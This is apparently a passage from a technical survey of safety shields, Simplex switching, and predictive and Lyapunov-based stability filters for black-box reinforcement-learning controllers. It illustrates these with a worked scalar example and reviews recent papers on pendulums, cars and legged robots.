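A policy trained behind a shield may come to depend on it. Phan and colleagues used two algorithms to train controllers for an inverted pendulum. During training, they replaced every unrecoverable action, and the controllers learned from the replacement. When they tested these controllers from 1,000 starting states, every run included at least one unrecoverable action. Controllers that were instead penalised for such actions during training produced none. Anyone considering removing a shield from a frozen policy therefore needs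 to know whether the policy was trained behind one.

### Continuous states and an unknown model

A game over finitely many cells becomes impractical when a system has many state variables. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) compares the alternatives. Simple if-then rules can reject an action but may not supply a safe one. A constraint solver can find a safe action when one exists, but can't guarantee that one always will exist. In the running example, a solver that only checks whether the next state is below 6 accepts 5.5 and has no safe action left three steps later. Kim and colleagues call a shield realisable if this can never happen.

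Other proposals replace parts of the hand-built shield with learned ones. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) estimates the safe set from data and replaces an unsafe action with either the safe action with the highest estimated value or the one nearest to the policy's choice. *RECREG* (2026) trains the backup alongside the main policy, so its estimate of the safe set depends on how well that training has gone.

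Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, keep an LQR backup with a precomputed invariant set, but learn the dynamics with a Gaussian process, which predicts the next state and how uncertain that prediction is. The shield predicts the effect of the policy's action followed by N steps of LQR, and surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid of likely states. It accepts the action if all the ellipsoids lie in the safe set and the last one also lies in the invariant set.

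The proof adds up a small risk for each step. With a risk of 0.0001 per step, a run of 1,000 steps should stay safe with probability at least 0.90. But the published formula sizes the ellipsoid using the one-dimensional normal distribution. In the 11 dimensions of the largest task, an ellipsoid of that size contains only about 76% of the probability. The check still limits the risk of crossing any single flat boundary at any single predicted step to 0.0001. These risks add up over the boundaries and predicted steps, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe is lower than stated.

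They tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. The comparison methods were model predictive shielding (MPS), its extension DMPS, which plans a better replacement action locally, and two methods that limit violations only on average, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. The table gives the average return for four of the tasks, with the probability of staying safe in brackets:

| Task | Gaussian process shield | MPS | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
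|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole at a target speed | 30.7 (1.00) | 43.2 (1.00) | 65.1 (1.00) | 152.0 (0.98) | 171.0 (0.81) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 (1.00) | 85.1 (1.00) | 81.2 (1.00) | −30.4 (0.995) | 73.2 (0.88) |
| Second obstacle course | 22.9 (1.00) | −1.8 (1.00) | 20.2 (1.00) | 15.3 (0.94) | 34.2 (0.00) |
| Hopping robot | 1000 (1.00) | 1000 (1.00) | 1000 (1.00) | 1005 (0.98) | 624 (0.00) |

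These figures are from the end of training. Earlier, while the Gaussian process was still poorly calibrated, the shielded system violated constraints. MPS and DMPS had the advantage of an exact dynamics model, and they ran without disturbances or sensor noise.

The return lost to shielding varies a lot between tasks. On the cart-pole, the shielded policy earned less than a fifth of PPO-Lagrangian's return. On the hopping robot, the verified invariant set was too small for the robot to hop, so the shield replaced the learned policy's action at every step with LQR's, which kept the robot upright and earned the bonus for not falling.

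### Safe but not stable

Suppose the shield in the running example accepts any action that keeps the next state between −5 and 5, and otherwise applies the clipped LQR action. The black-box policy is u = 0.5x, also clipped. Starting from 1, the state goes to 1.70, 2.89 and 4.47. The shield rejects the next black-box action, and LQR lowers the state through 4.36, 4.23, 4.08, 3.90, 3.68 and 3.41 to 3.09. This is below 3.33, so the shield accepts another black-box action, which raises the state to 4.71. LQR then needs ten steps to lower the state to 3.22, and the next black-box action raises it to 4.86.

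Once the state has passed 3.33, it cycles forever within the range 3 to 5, so the system stays safe but never gets near its target. The black-box policy supplies only about one action in 15, but that is enough to cancel all the progress LQR makes towards the target. Every step in this range adds at least 10 to the cost, whereas LQR alone would have had a total cost of 1.95 from the same start.

The shield is working as designed, since 4.9 and 0.1 are equally acceptable under its rule. Bastani notes the same limitation in the function he uses to verify the invariant set. The function must not increase under the backup controller but need not decrease, so it proves safety but not stability. His shield also returns control to the learned policy as soon as that is safe, which keeps the cycle going here.

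### When the model is wrong

Cycling near the edge of the recoverable set also leaves little room for model error. Suppose the true coefficient in the running example is 1.25 instead of 1.2. The backup can then recover only from states below 4, but the shield still uses a limit of 5. Starting from 1, the state moves to 1.75 and then 3.06. At 3.06, the shield predicts a next state of 4.68 and accepts the action, but the true next state is 4.83. LQR applies full force from then on, but the state still rises to 5.04, 5.29 and 5.62, and breaks the constraint at 6.02. LQR alone would have brought this system to the target, so a model error of about 4% makes the shielded system perform worse than the backup.

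A designer who knows that the coefficient may be as high as 1.25 can plan for the worst case. The shield then uses 4 as the limit and accepts outward pushes only below 2.4. A disturbance of up to 0.1 per step, with the original coefficient, lowers the limit to 4.5. Each guarantee depends on knowledge of this kind:

| Method | What must be known | What an error can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A verified backup, its recoverable set and the possible effects of one action | The switch comes too late |
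| Black-Box Simplex | A model accurate over the whole command sequence, and one safe sequence at the start | A stored sequence leads to a violation |
| Game-based shield | An abstraction that includes everything the real system can do | The guarantee ends once the system does something the abstraction excludes |
| Model predictive shielding | The exact, deterministic dynamics and an invariant set for the backup | The shield accepts a state from which the backup cannot recover |
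| Gaussian process shield | An invariant set for the true system, a bound on disturbances and a calibrated model | Violations occur while the model's uncertainty is too small |

The construction of the game-based shield counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the controller, so the shield may allow every action after such behaviour occurs. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends Bastani's method to random dynamics, but Goodall and Belardinelli object that it relies on heuristics that break the safety guarantee.

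All these methods need from the black-box policy is one action per step. They require no knowledge of how the policy works, and the guarantee holds however bad the policy is.

### Restricting the return to the learned policy

Traditional Simplex, according to Phan and colleagues, leaves the backup in control permanently after the first switch. In the running example, this breaks the cycle, and the state peaks at 4.47 and is within 0.1 of the target by step 17. But the backup never takes over if the policy never proposes an unrecoverable action. For example, the feedback u = −0.2x would hold the state at 1 forever.

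Phan and colleagues prefer to return control to the learned policy, but under a stricter condition than the one for taking it away. One version simulates the learned policy for T steps and returns control only if no new switch would occur in that time. With T = 10, the running example's policy regains control when LQR has brought the state down to 0.012, and 11 steps later the state is back at 3.8. The cycle is longer but still never ends, because a frozen policy repeats its mistake. In Phan and colleagues' design, the neural network retrains while the backup is in control, so it may have improved by the time it returns.

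*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to settle under the backup controller for a minimum dwell time before the learned controller resumes control. If the learned policy is unstable, a longer dwell time only makes the next excursion start closer to the target.

The specification can also require progress. Maderbacher and colleagues' method can enforce requirements such as "whenever |x| exceeds 1, it returns below 1 within 20 steps". This rules out endless cycling between 3 and 5, but still permits endless excursions of less than 20 steps each. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields that enforce a broader class of requirements on already trained policies, including requirements that something eventually happens. Such a shield could require the state to enter a small region and stay there, if a finite abstraction is precise enough to show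 this is possible.

Like the decreasing λ and critic-based switching, a limit on the total number of black-box actions guarantees convergence more directly, but the learned policy is useless once the limit is reached.

The shield can also keep using the policy indefinitely if the set it protects shrinks over time. Let V be a Lyapunov function for the backup, and let c(t) be a bound that starts at or above V(x(0)) and falls towards zero, no faster than the backup can lower V. The shield accepts the policy's action only if the next state satisfies V ≤ c(t+1). If V is within the current bound, the backup can keep it within the next one, so a suitable action is always available. V therefore converges to zero whatever the policy proposes.

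In the running example, the limit |x(t)| ≤ 0.9ᵗ works when the state starts at 1. The shield rejects the first black-box action and uses LQR instead, which lowers the state to 0.41. The next black-box action raises the state to 0.69, which is within the limit of 0.81, so the shield accepts it. LQR then lowers the state to 0.28, and another accepted black-box action raises it to 0.48. The black-box policy still pushes the state the wrong way, but the limit on the state shrinks with each step.

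When |x| is above 3.33, the limit has to fall by less than 10% per step, because the actuator is too weak for LQR to reduce the state that quickly. With persistent disturbances, the limit must also stop above zero, because the backup cannot bring the state all the way to the target. After a large gust, the user would have to raise the limit to cover the new state, and the guarantee of convergence would restart from there.

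## Safety and stability filters: changing each action as little as possible

When a shield rejects an action, it substitutes the backup's action, even if a small correction would have been enough. A filter makes the smallest sufficient correction. At each step it takes the black-box action û and applies the action u that solves

minimise ‖u − û‖² subject to a constraint on u in the current state.

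If û already meets the constraint, the filter leaves it unchanged. Like a shield, a filter needs only one action per step from the policy. A constraint that keeps the state inside a suitable set guarantees safety, while one that makes a Lyapunov function decrease at every step guarantees stability, and the learned policy can stay in use for as long as the system runs.

### Barrier functions

A control barrier function b describes a safe set by being zero or positive inside it and negative outside. In the discrete-time form that Schoellig and colleagues give, the constraint on u is

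b(x(t+1)) − b(x(t)) ≥ −α(b(x(t))),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 and α(r) ≤ r. The value of b is the remaining margin, and α limits how much of it a single step may use. At the edge of the set α is zero, so the state cannot leave.

This works only if every state in the set has an allowed action that meets the constraint. Suppose again that the running example limits actions to between −1 and 1 and requires |x| ≤ 6. The function b = 6 − |x| fails, because even the action −1 takes the state from 5.9 to 6.08. The function b = 5 − |x| works, because the action −1 holds the state at 5.

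With α(r) = r, the filter accepts any next state up to 5. The black-box policy u = 0.5x, clipped at 1, again takes the state from 1 to 4.47 in three steps. The filter then stops the state at exactly 5 and holds it there by applying −1 at every step. With α(r) = 0.2r, the state goes through 1.70, 2.36, 2.89, 3.31 and 3.65, approaching the same edge more slowly. The filter keeps the system at the edge instead of making it cycle between 3 and 5, as the shield did. The stage cost at the edge is 26, and any outward disturbance there, however small, puts the state beyond recovery.

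Finding b is the hard part. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest possible safe set on a grid of states, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Barrier functions usually cover only part of that set, and Schoellig and colleagues describe them as difficult to construct for nonlinear systems. Once b is known, the filter handles only one extra constraint at each step.

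### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter avoids computing a large safe set by planning an escape at every step. It chooses a sequence of actions u₀, …, u_(T−1) that solves

minimise ‖u₀ − û‖² subject to
x₀ = x, x_(i+1) = f(x_i, u_i),
every x_i and u_i within its limits, and x_T in S_f,

where f is now the whole model of the dynamics. As in MPC, the filter applies only u₀ and then plans again. The terminal set S_f can be small, but it must be invariant under some known controller that respects the limits.

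If the model is exact, the filter stays feasible because it can reuse its last plan. After u₀, the rest of that plan still leads into S_f, and the known controller can supply one more action that keeps the state there. This filter searches over all possible plans, whereas model predictive shielding simulates one fixed backup policy.

In the running example, S_f can be the states between −1 and 1, with LQR as the known controller. The state then settles at 3.07 under a filter with T = 5, and at 4.22 under one with T = 10. A longer horizon allows the policy to move the state further from the target, and this policy does so. If the model and the limits are linear, the optimisation is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. For nonlinear models it is generally non-convex.

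### Requiring progress

A stability filter needs a control Lyapunov function V, which is an energy-like function of the state. At every state except the target, some action must be able to lower V. Any Lyapunov function for the fallback's closed loop qualifies, because the fallback's action lowers it. The constraint could then be V(x(t+1)) ≤ γV(x(t)) for some factor γ below 1.

Suppose the filter in the running example requires |x| to shrink by at least 10% per step, with no limit on the actions. It accepts u only if |1.2x + u| ≤ 0.9|x|, so the gain must be between −2.1 and −0.3. It changes u = 0.5x to u = −0.3x, and the state decays as 0.9ᵗ. The state never exceeds its starting value, whereas the decreasing λ allowed a peak of 6.3 times the start at α = 0.1. The policy's consistency error also doesn't have to be finite. At x = 0 the only acceptable action is 0, so the filter removes a constant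 offset in the policy's output.

This constraint depends on the current state, whereas the shield's limit shrinks with elapsed time, so the constraint needs no reset after a gust. But it also prevents the policy from ever pushing the state outwards, even briefly.

The smallest change to the action need not be cheap. The required rate decides how much a bad policy can cost and how often the filter overrules a good one. The table gives total costs from a start at 1. In the last column the true residual is −0.5x, and u = −0.39x is the best policy for that system:

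| Controller | u = 0.5x, exact model | u = −0.39x, residual −0.5x |
|---|---|---|
| LQR alone | 1.95 | 1.64 |
| Filter requiring 10% shrinkage | 5.74 | 1.27 |
| Filter requiring 50% shrinkage | 1.99 | 1.49 |

The stricter filter overrules the good policy because it judges actions by the model, which predicts that the state will shrink by only 19%.

With more than one state variable, distance from the target may not work as V. Consider a cart whose position changes by its velocity at each step and whose velocity changes by u. From position 1 and velocity 0, the next position is 1 whatever the action, so the distance cannot shrink in that step. The LQR function xᵀPx, with Q = I and R = 1, falls from 2.95 to 1.77 under the LQR action, because it also depends on velocity and is lower when the cart moves towards the target at this speed.

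Actuator limits can make the constraint impossible to meet. If |u| ≤ 1 in the running example, this happens beyond |x| ≈ 3.33, although LQR can still recover from some of those states. One remedy is a soft constraint, which penalises violations instead of forbidding them. Schoellig and colleagues describe this approach for safety limits. With a large enough penalty, the filter applies u = −1 at x = 4 and keeps doing so until the original constraint can be met again.

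### Allowing for model error

A filter that makes the smallest correction leaves the closed loop at the limit of the constraint, so the loop tolerates less model error than it would under the fallback controller. In the running example, if the true residual is 0.3x, LQR multiplies the state by 0.71 per step, while the filtered policy, u = −0.3x, multiplies it by 1.2 and diverges.

The constraint therefore has to cover the worst case. If the residual is at most 0.2(|x| + |u|), the filter should require

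|1.2x + u| + 0.2(|x| + |u|) ≤ 0.9|x|.

The allowed gains narrow to between about −1.58 and −0.63. The black-box action becomes −0.63x, and with a residual of 0.3x the state now shrinks by 12% or 13% per step. This calculation requires a bound on the residual's size but not on its rate of change. If the factor rises from 0.2 to above about 0.41, no action meets the constraint. With |u| ≤ 1 and the factor at 0.2, the constraint can be met only up to |x| = 1.6.

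*Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020) develops this idea for systems with many variables. It projects a neural network's output onto a set of actions that stabilise every system in a specified family of uncertain linear models. In simulations, these policies performed better than robust versions of LQR and stayed stable under the worst perturbations allowed, unlike ordinary LQR and networks without the projection. The policies were trained with the projection in place. Adding it to a frozen policy gives the same stability guarantee, but that policy will not have been trained to choose actions that work well after projection.

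Disturbances that do not fade near the target also do more harm under a filter than under LQR. With an exact model and a disturbance of up to 0.1 per step, LQR keeps the running example within 0.17 of the target in the long run. The 10% filter with u = 0.5x guarantees only that it stays within 1.

### A budget for the planned cost

A predictive filter can supply its own Lyapunov function. Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, add one constraint to the predictive safety filter: the cost of the plan,

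J = Σ ℓ(x_i, u_i) + V_f(x_N),

must not exceed a budget. Here ℓ is the cost of a step, N is the planning horizon, and V_f is a terminal cost that covers everything after the plan ends. The first budget is a chosen multiple, at least 1, of the lowest possible J. Each later budget is the J of the plan just chosen, minus ζ times the cost of the step just taken, where ζ lies between a positive minimum and 1. The shifted plan always fits this budget, because moving one step along it removes the full cost of that step. J therefore falls until the state reaches the target, whatever the policy proposes.

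In the running example with N = 1, no limits and V_f = 1.95x², an action that differs from LQR's by d has a planned cost of 1.95x² + 2.95d². If the state starts at 1 and the first budget is four times the minimum, that budget is 7.81. The first black-box action has a planned cost of 6.89, so the filter accepts it and the state rises to 1.70. With ζ = 1, the next budget is 5.64, exactly the minimum from there, so LQR acts alone from then on. With ζ = 0.1, the next budget is 6.77, so the black-box policy keeps some influence. The state then goes to 1.31, 1.55 and 1.35 and converges slowly.

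Adding up the budgets bounds the total cost, which on an exact model is at most the first budget divided by the smallest ζ. In this example, choosing ζ = 1 guarantees a cost of at most four times LQR's. With ζ = 0.1, the bound is 40 times LQR's cost, and the actual cost is about 35 times. With the decreasing λ, no such bound holds for every policy.

Milios and colleagues distinguish two kinds of stability. The rule above gives the first, which they call bounded convergence. A small initial deviation stays small and eventually vanishes, but if some of the budget remains when the state reaches the target, the policy may push the state away again. They suggest this version for collecting data, where the system should explore and then return for the next run. The second, uniform asymptotic stability, also requires the budget to shrink as the state approaches the target, so that a system at the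 target stays there.

For N = 1 and ζ = 1, the stronger version becomes the classical constraint V_f(x(t+1)) ≤ V_f(x(t)) − ℓ(x(t), u(t)). With V_f = 1.95x², only the LQR action satisfies this constraint, so the filter would override any other proposed action. Doubling V_f allows gains from −1.55 to −0.36. A function used to prove the fallback stable can therefore leave a learned policy no choice of action until the designer adds slack, as the doubling does here.

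Didier, Zanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive stability filters for nonlinear dynamical systems affected by disturbances*, give the designer a setting for this slack and extend the guarantee to bounded disturbances. At each step their filter keeps a reference plan, which it gets by shifting the last plan and correcting it for the observed disturbance, or from the fallback near the target. The cost of the next plan must be lower than that of the reference plan by at least (1 − ρ) times the reference plan's first step cost. Near the target in the running example, this has the following effect:

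| ρ | Required shrinkage per step | Allowed gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | −1.61 to −0.79 |
| 0.77 | 10% | −2.1 to −0.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.4% | −2.20 to −0.20 |

A form of input-to-state stability provably holds for any fixed ρ with 0 ≤ ρ < 1. The proof needs only a feasible plan at each step, so the computer can stop optimising before it finds the best one. To leave room for disturbances, the filter tightens the limits on the planned states and actions. In the running example, with disturbances of up to 0.1 and LQR corrections, it must reserve up to 0.17 of the state range and 0.13 of the action range.

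In simulation, a miniature car had to return to its lane after a slippery patch, with a deliberately poor feedback controller as the policy. The plain safety filter kept the car within its limits. Both ρ = 0 and ρ = 0.99 also stabilised it, and the larger value led to fewer interventions and slower convergence. The filter used a linear model, and the assumed disturbances only approximately covered the neglected nonlinearity, so the runs with the nonlinear car are evidence of robustness more than a test of the theorem.

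### Where the Lyapunov function comes from

LQR design also produces V = xᵀPx, so the user needs only A, B and a bound on the residual. For a strongly nonlinear system, this function may work only in a small region around the target, and a learned function might cover a larger region.

In *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, Pauli and Barreau (2026) train V and a controller together. Their network architecture ensures that V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, so only the decrease of V remains to be checked. Training needs the equations of motion, which must be linear in the action. They searched numerically and found no state where the learned V failed, but they note that this is not a formal certificate. In both of their test systems, the quadratic function from LQR already worked everywhere, so a learned function was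 not strictly necessary.

Other methods certify a closed loop that already exists. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, start from the value function of a trained policy and add a neural correction. They also relax the decrease condition to

(1/M) Σ σ_i(x)·V(x_i) < V(x), summed over i from 1 to M,

where x_i is the state i steps later and the non-negative weights σ_i average at least 1. V may therefore rise for a few steps if it falls enough later. The matrix loop from the first section, with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5), shows why this helps. Its state can grow tenfold, but after eight steps every state is at most 0.63 of its original length. Plain distance therefore satisfies the condition with M = 8 and all the weight on the last step.

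Long and colleagues applied the method to fixed policies for swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. The condition held at all 10,000 test states for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 for the cart, but violations could still lie between those states. They obtained formal proofs only for controllers trained together with their certificates, on systems with up to six state variables. For these controllers, raising M from 1 to 3 enlarged the certified region from 42.9 to 89.6 for a pendulum, but only from 103 to 114 for a simulated quadrotor.

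A black-box policy with such a certificate needs no filter under the certified conditions. The filter can also use a certificate for the fallback, but a function that may rise for several steps does not fit a one-step constraint. Long and colleagues show how to convert such a function into an ordinary Lyapunov function.

In *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025) prove stability without the system's equations. They need a Lipschitz constant for the closed loop and the ability to sample its motion from any chosen state. For a discrete-time version of the argument, suppose the user knows only that the LQR loop in the running example has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. Sampling from x = 1 gives a next state of 0.41, so from any state within δ of 1, the next state has size at most 0.41 + 2δ. This proves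 that |x| falls from every state between about 0.80 and 1.59. Seven samples cover the range from 0.01 to 1, but 78 are needed if the known bound is 20.

Their algorithm works in continuous time and adds samples only where the proof needs them. It proposes a quadratic V, divides the region into simplices with sampled states at the corners, and uses a solver to find a state where the samples do not yet prove that V decreases, which becomes the next sample. For the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable test system, the algorithm needed fewer than 500 samples, compared with 9 million for an earlier method with evenly spaced samples. After about 78,000 samples, it failed to certify a pendulum under a neural controller that reacts so sharply that the Lipschitz constant is around 10,000. All the tests had two or three state variables.

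| Source of V | Access needed | What verifies the decrease |
|---|---|---|
| LQR | A, B and a bound on the residual | The Riccati equation, for errors within the bound |
| Pauli and Barreau | Equations of motion, linear in the action | A separate check after training |
| Long and colleagues, fixed policy | The policy, its value function and simulated runs | Tests at sampled states |
| Hsieh and colleagues | Samples from any state and a Lipschitz constant | A proof for the chosen region, except a small ball around the target |

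Even with a certificate for an unknown closed loop, a filter needs a model of the effect of u, because it has to predict how V will change under an action that perhaps neither controller has taken in the current state.

### Reaching a target and staying there

A learned function of both state and action can replace that model. In *Winning a Won Game*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) train such functions for what they call strict reach-avoid-stay tasks, in which a system must avoid failure, reach a target set and never leave it after first entering. In their paper, "black-box" refers to the dynamics, meaning that the user can query a simulator for the next state but does not have its equations.

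Training has two stages. The first learns a stay value, which is zero or positive in the states from which the system can remain safely in the target forever, even under the worst allowed disturbance. The second learns a reach-avoid value for getting to those states without failing or entering the target somewhere it cannot stay. In both stages, one network chooses actions and an opposing network chooses disturbances. The filter then applies the action closest to the policy's proposal for which

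min Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x)), with the minimum over disturbances d.

V is the value for the current stage, Q is the same value after trying action u under disturbance d, and β is an increasing function with β(r) ≤ r. This is a barrier constraint whose safe set is the states from which the task can still succeed.

For exact values, Oh and colleagues prove that the filter keeps the task achievable from almost every state where it was achievable at the start. They also prove that a system that enters the staying region remains there, but not that it will enter. Suppose the target in the running example is |x| ≤ 1 and the policy is u = −0.2x, which holds the state at 3. The filter never intervenes because the target remains reachable at every step, even though the policy never reaches it. The 10% constraint would change the action to −0.3x and bring the state into the target range.

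They compared their filter with one that only avoids failure and one that adds reaching the target but not staying there. In simulated races between small cars, each controlled by a fixed planner, an overtake counted only if the car kept its lead for five seconds. In the other task, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a 25-centimetre gap while an adversary pushed it with up to 30 newtons. Each filter ran 1,000 times per task:

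| Filter | Races without a collision | Overtakes per race | Robot crossed the gap | Robot crossed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid failure | 98.2% | 1.00 | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Reach and avoid | 56.8% | 3.59 | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Reach, avoid and stay | 98.0% | 9.63 | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The failure-avoiding filter kept its car safe in the races by holding it behind a slower one. The reach-and-avoid filter often got the robot across the gap but did not prepare it to land. The full filter also produced a successful jump on a physical robot.

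The robot's own policy only walked towards the far side, so the filter had to produce the crouch, jump and landing. The closest acceptable action can therefore be very different from the proposed one. In this case, much of the skill came from the networks the filter used.

Those networks are approximations, and Oh and colleagues state that the guarantees "do not automatically extend to learned values and policies". The results show this, as 2% of the races included a collision although the simulator had no disturbances, and about 13% of the jumps failed. Oh and colleagues suggest conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out test runs to bound the probability of error, to obtain a probabilistic guarantee after training.
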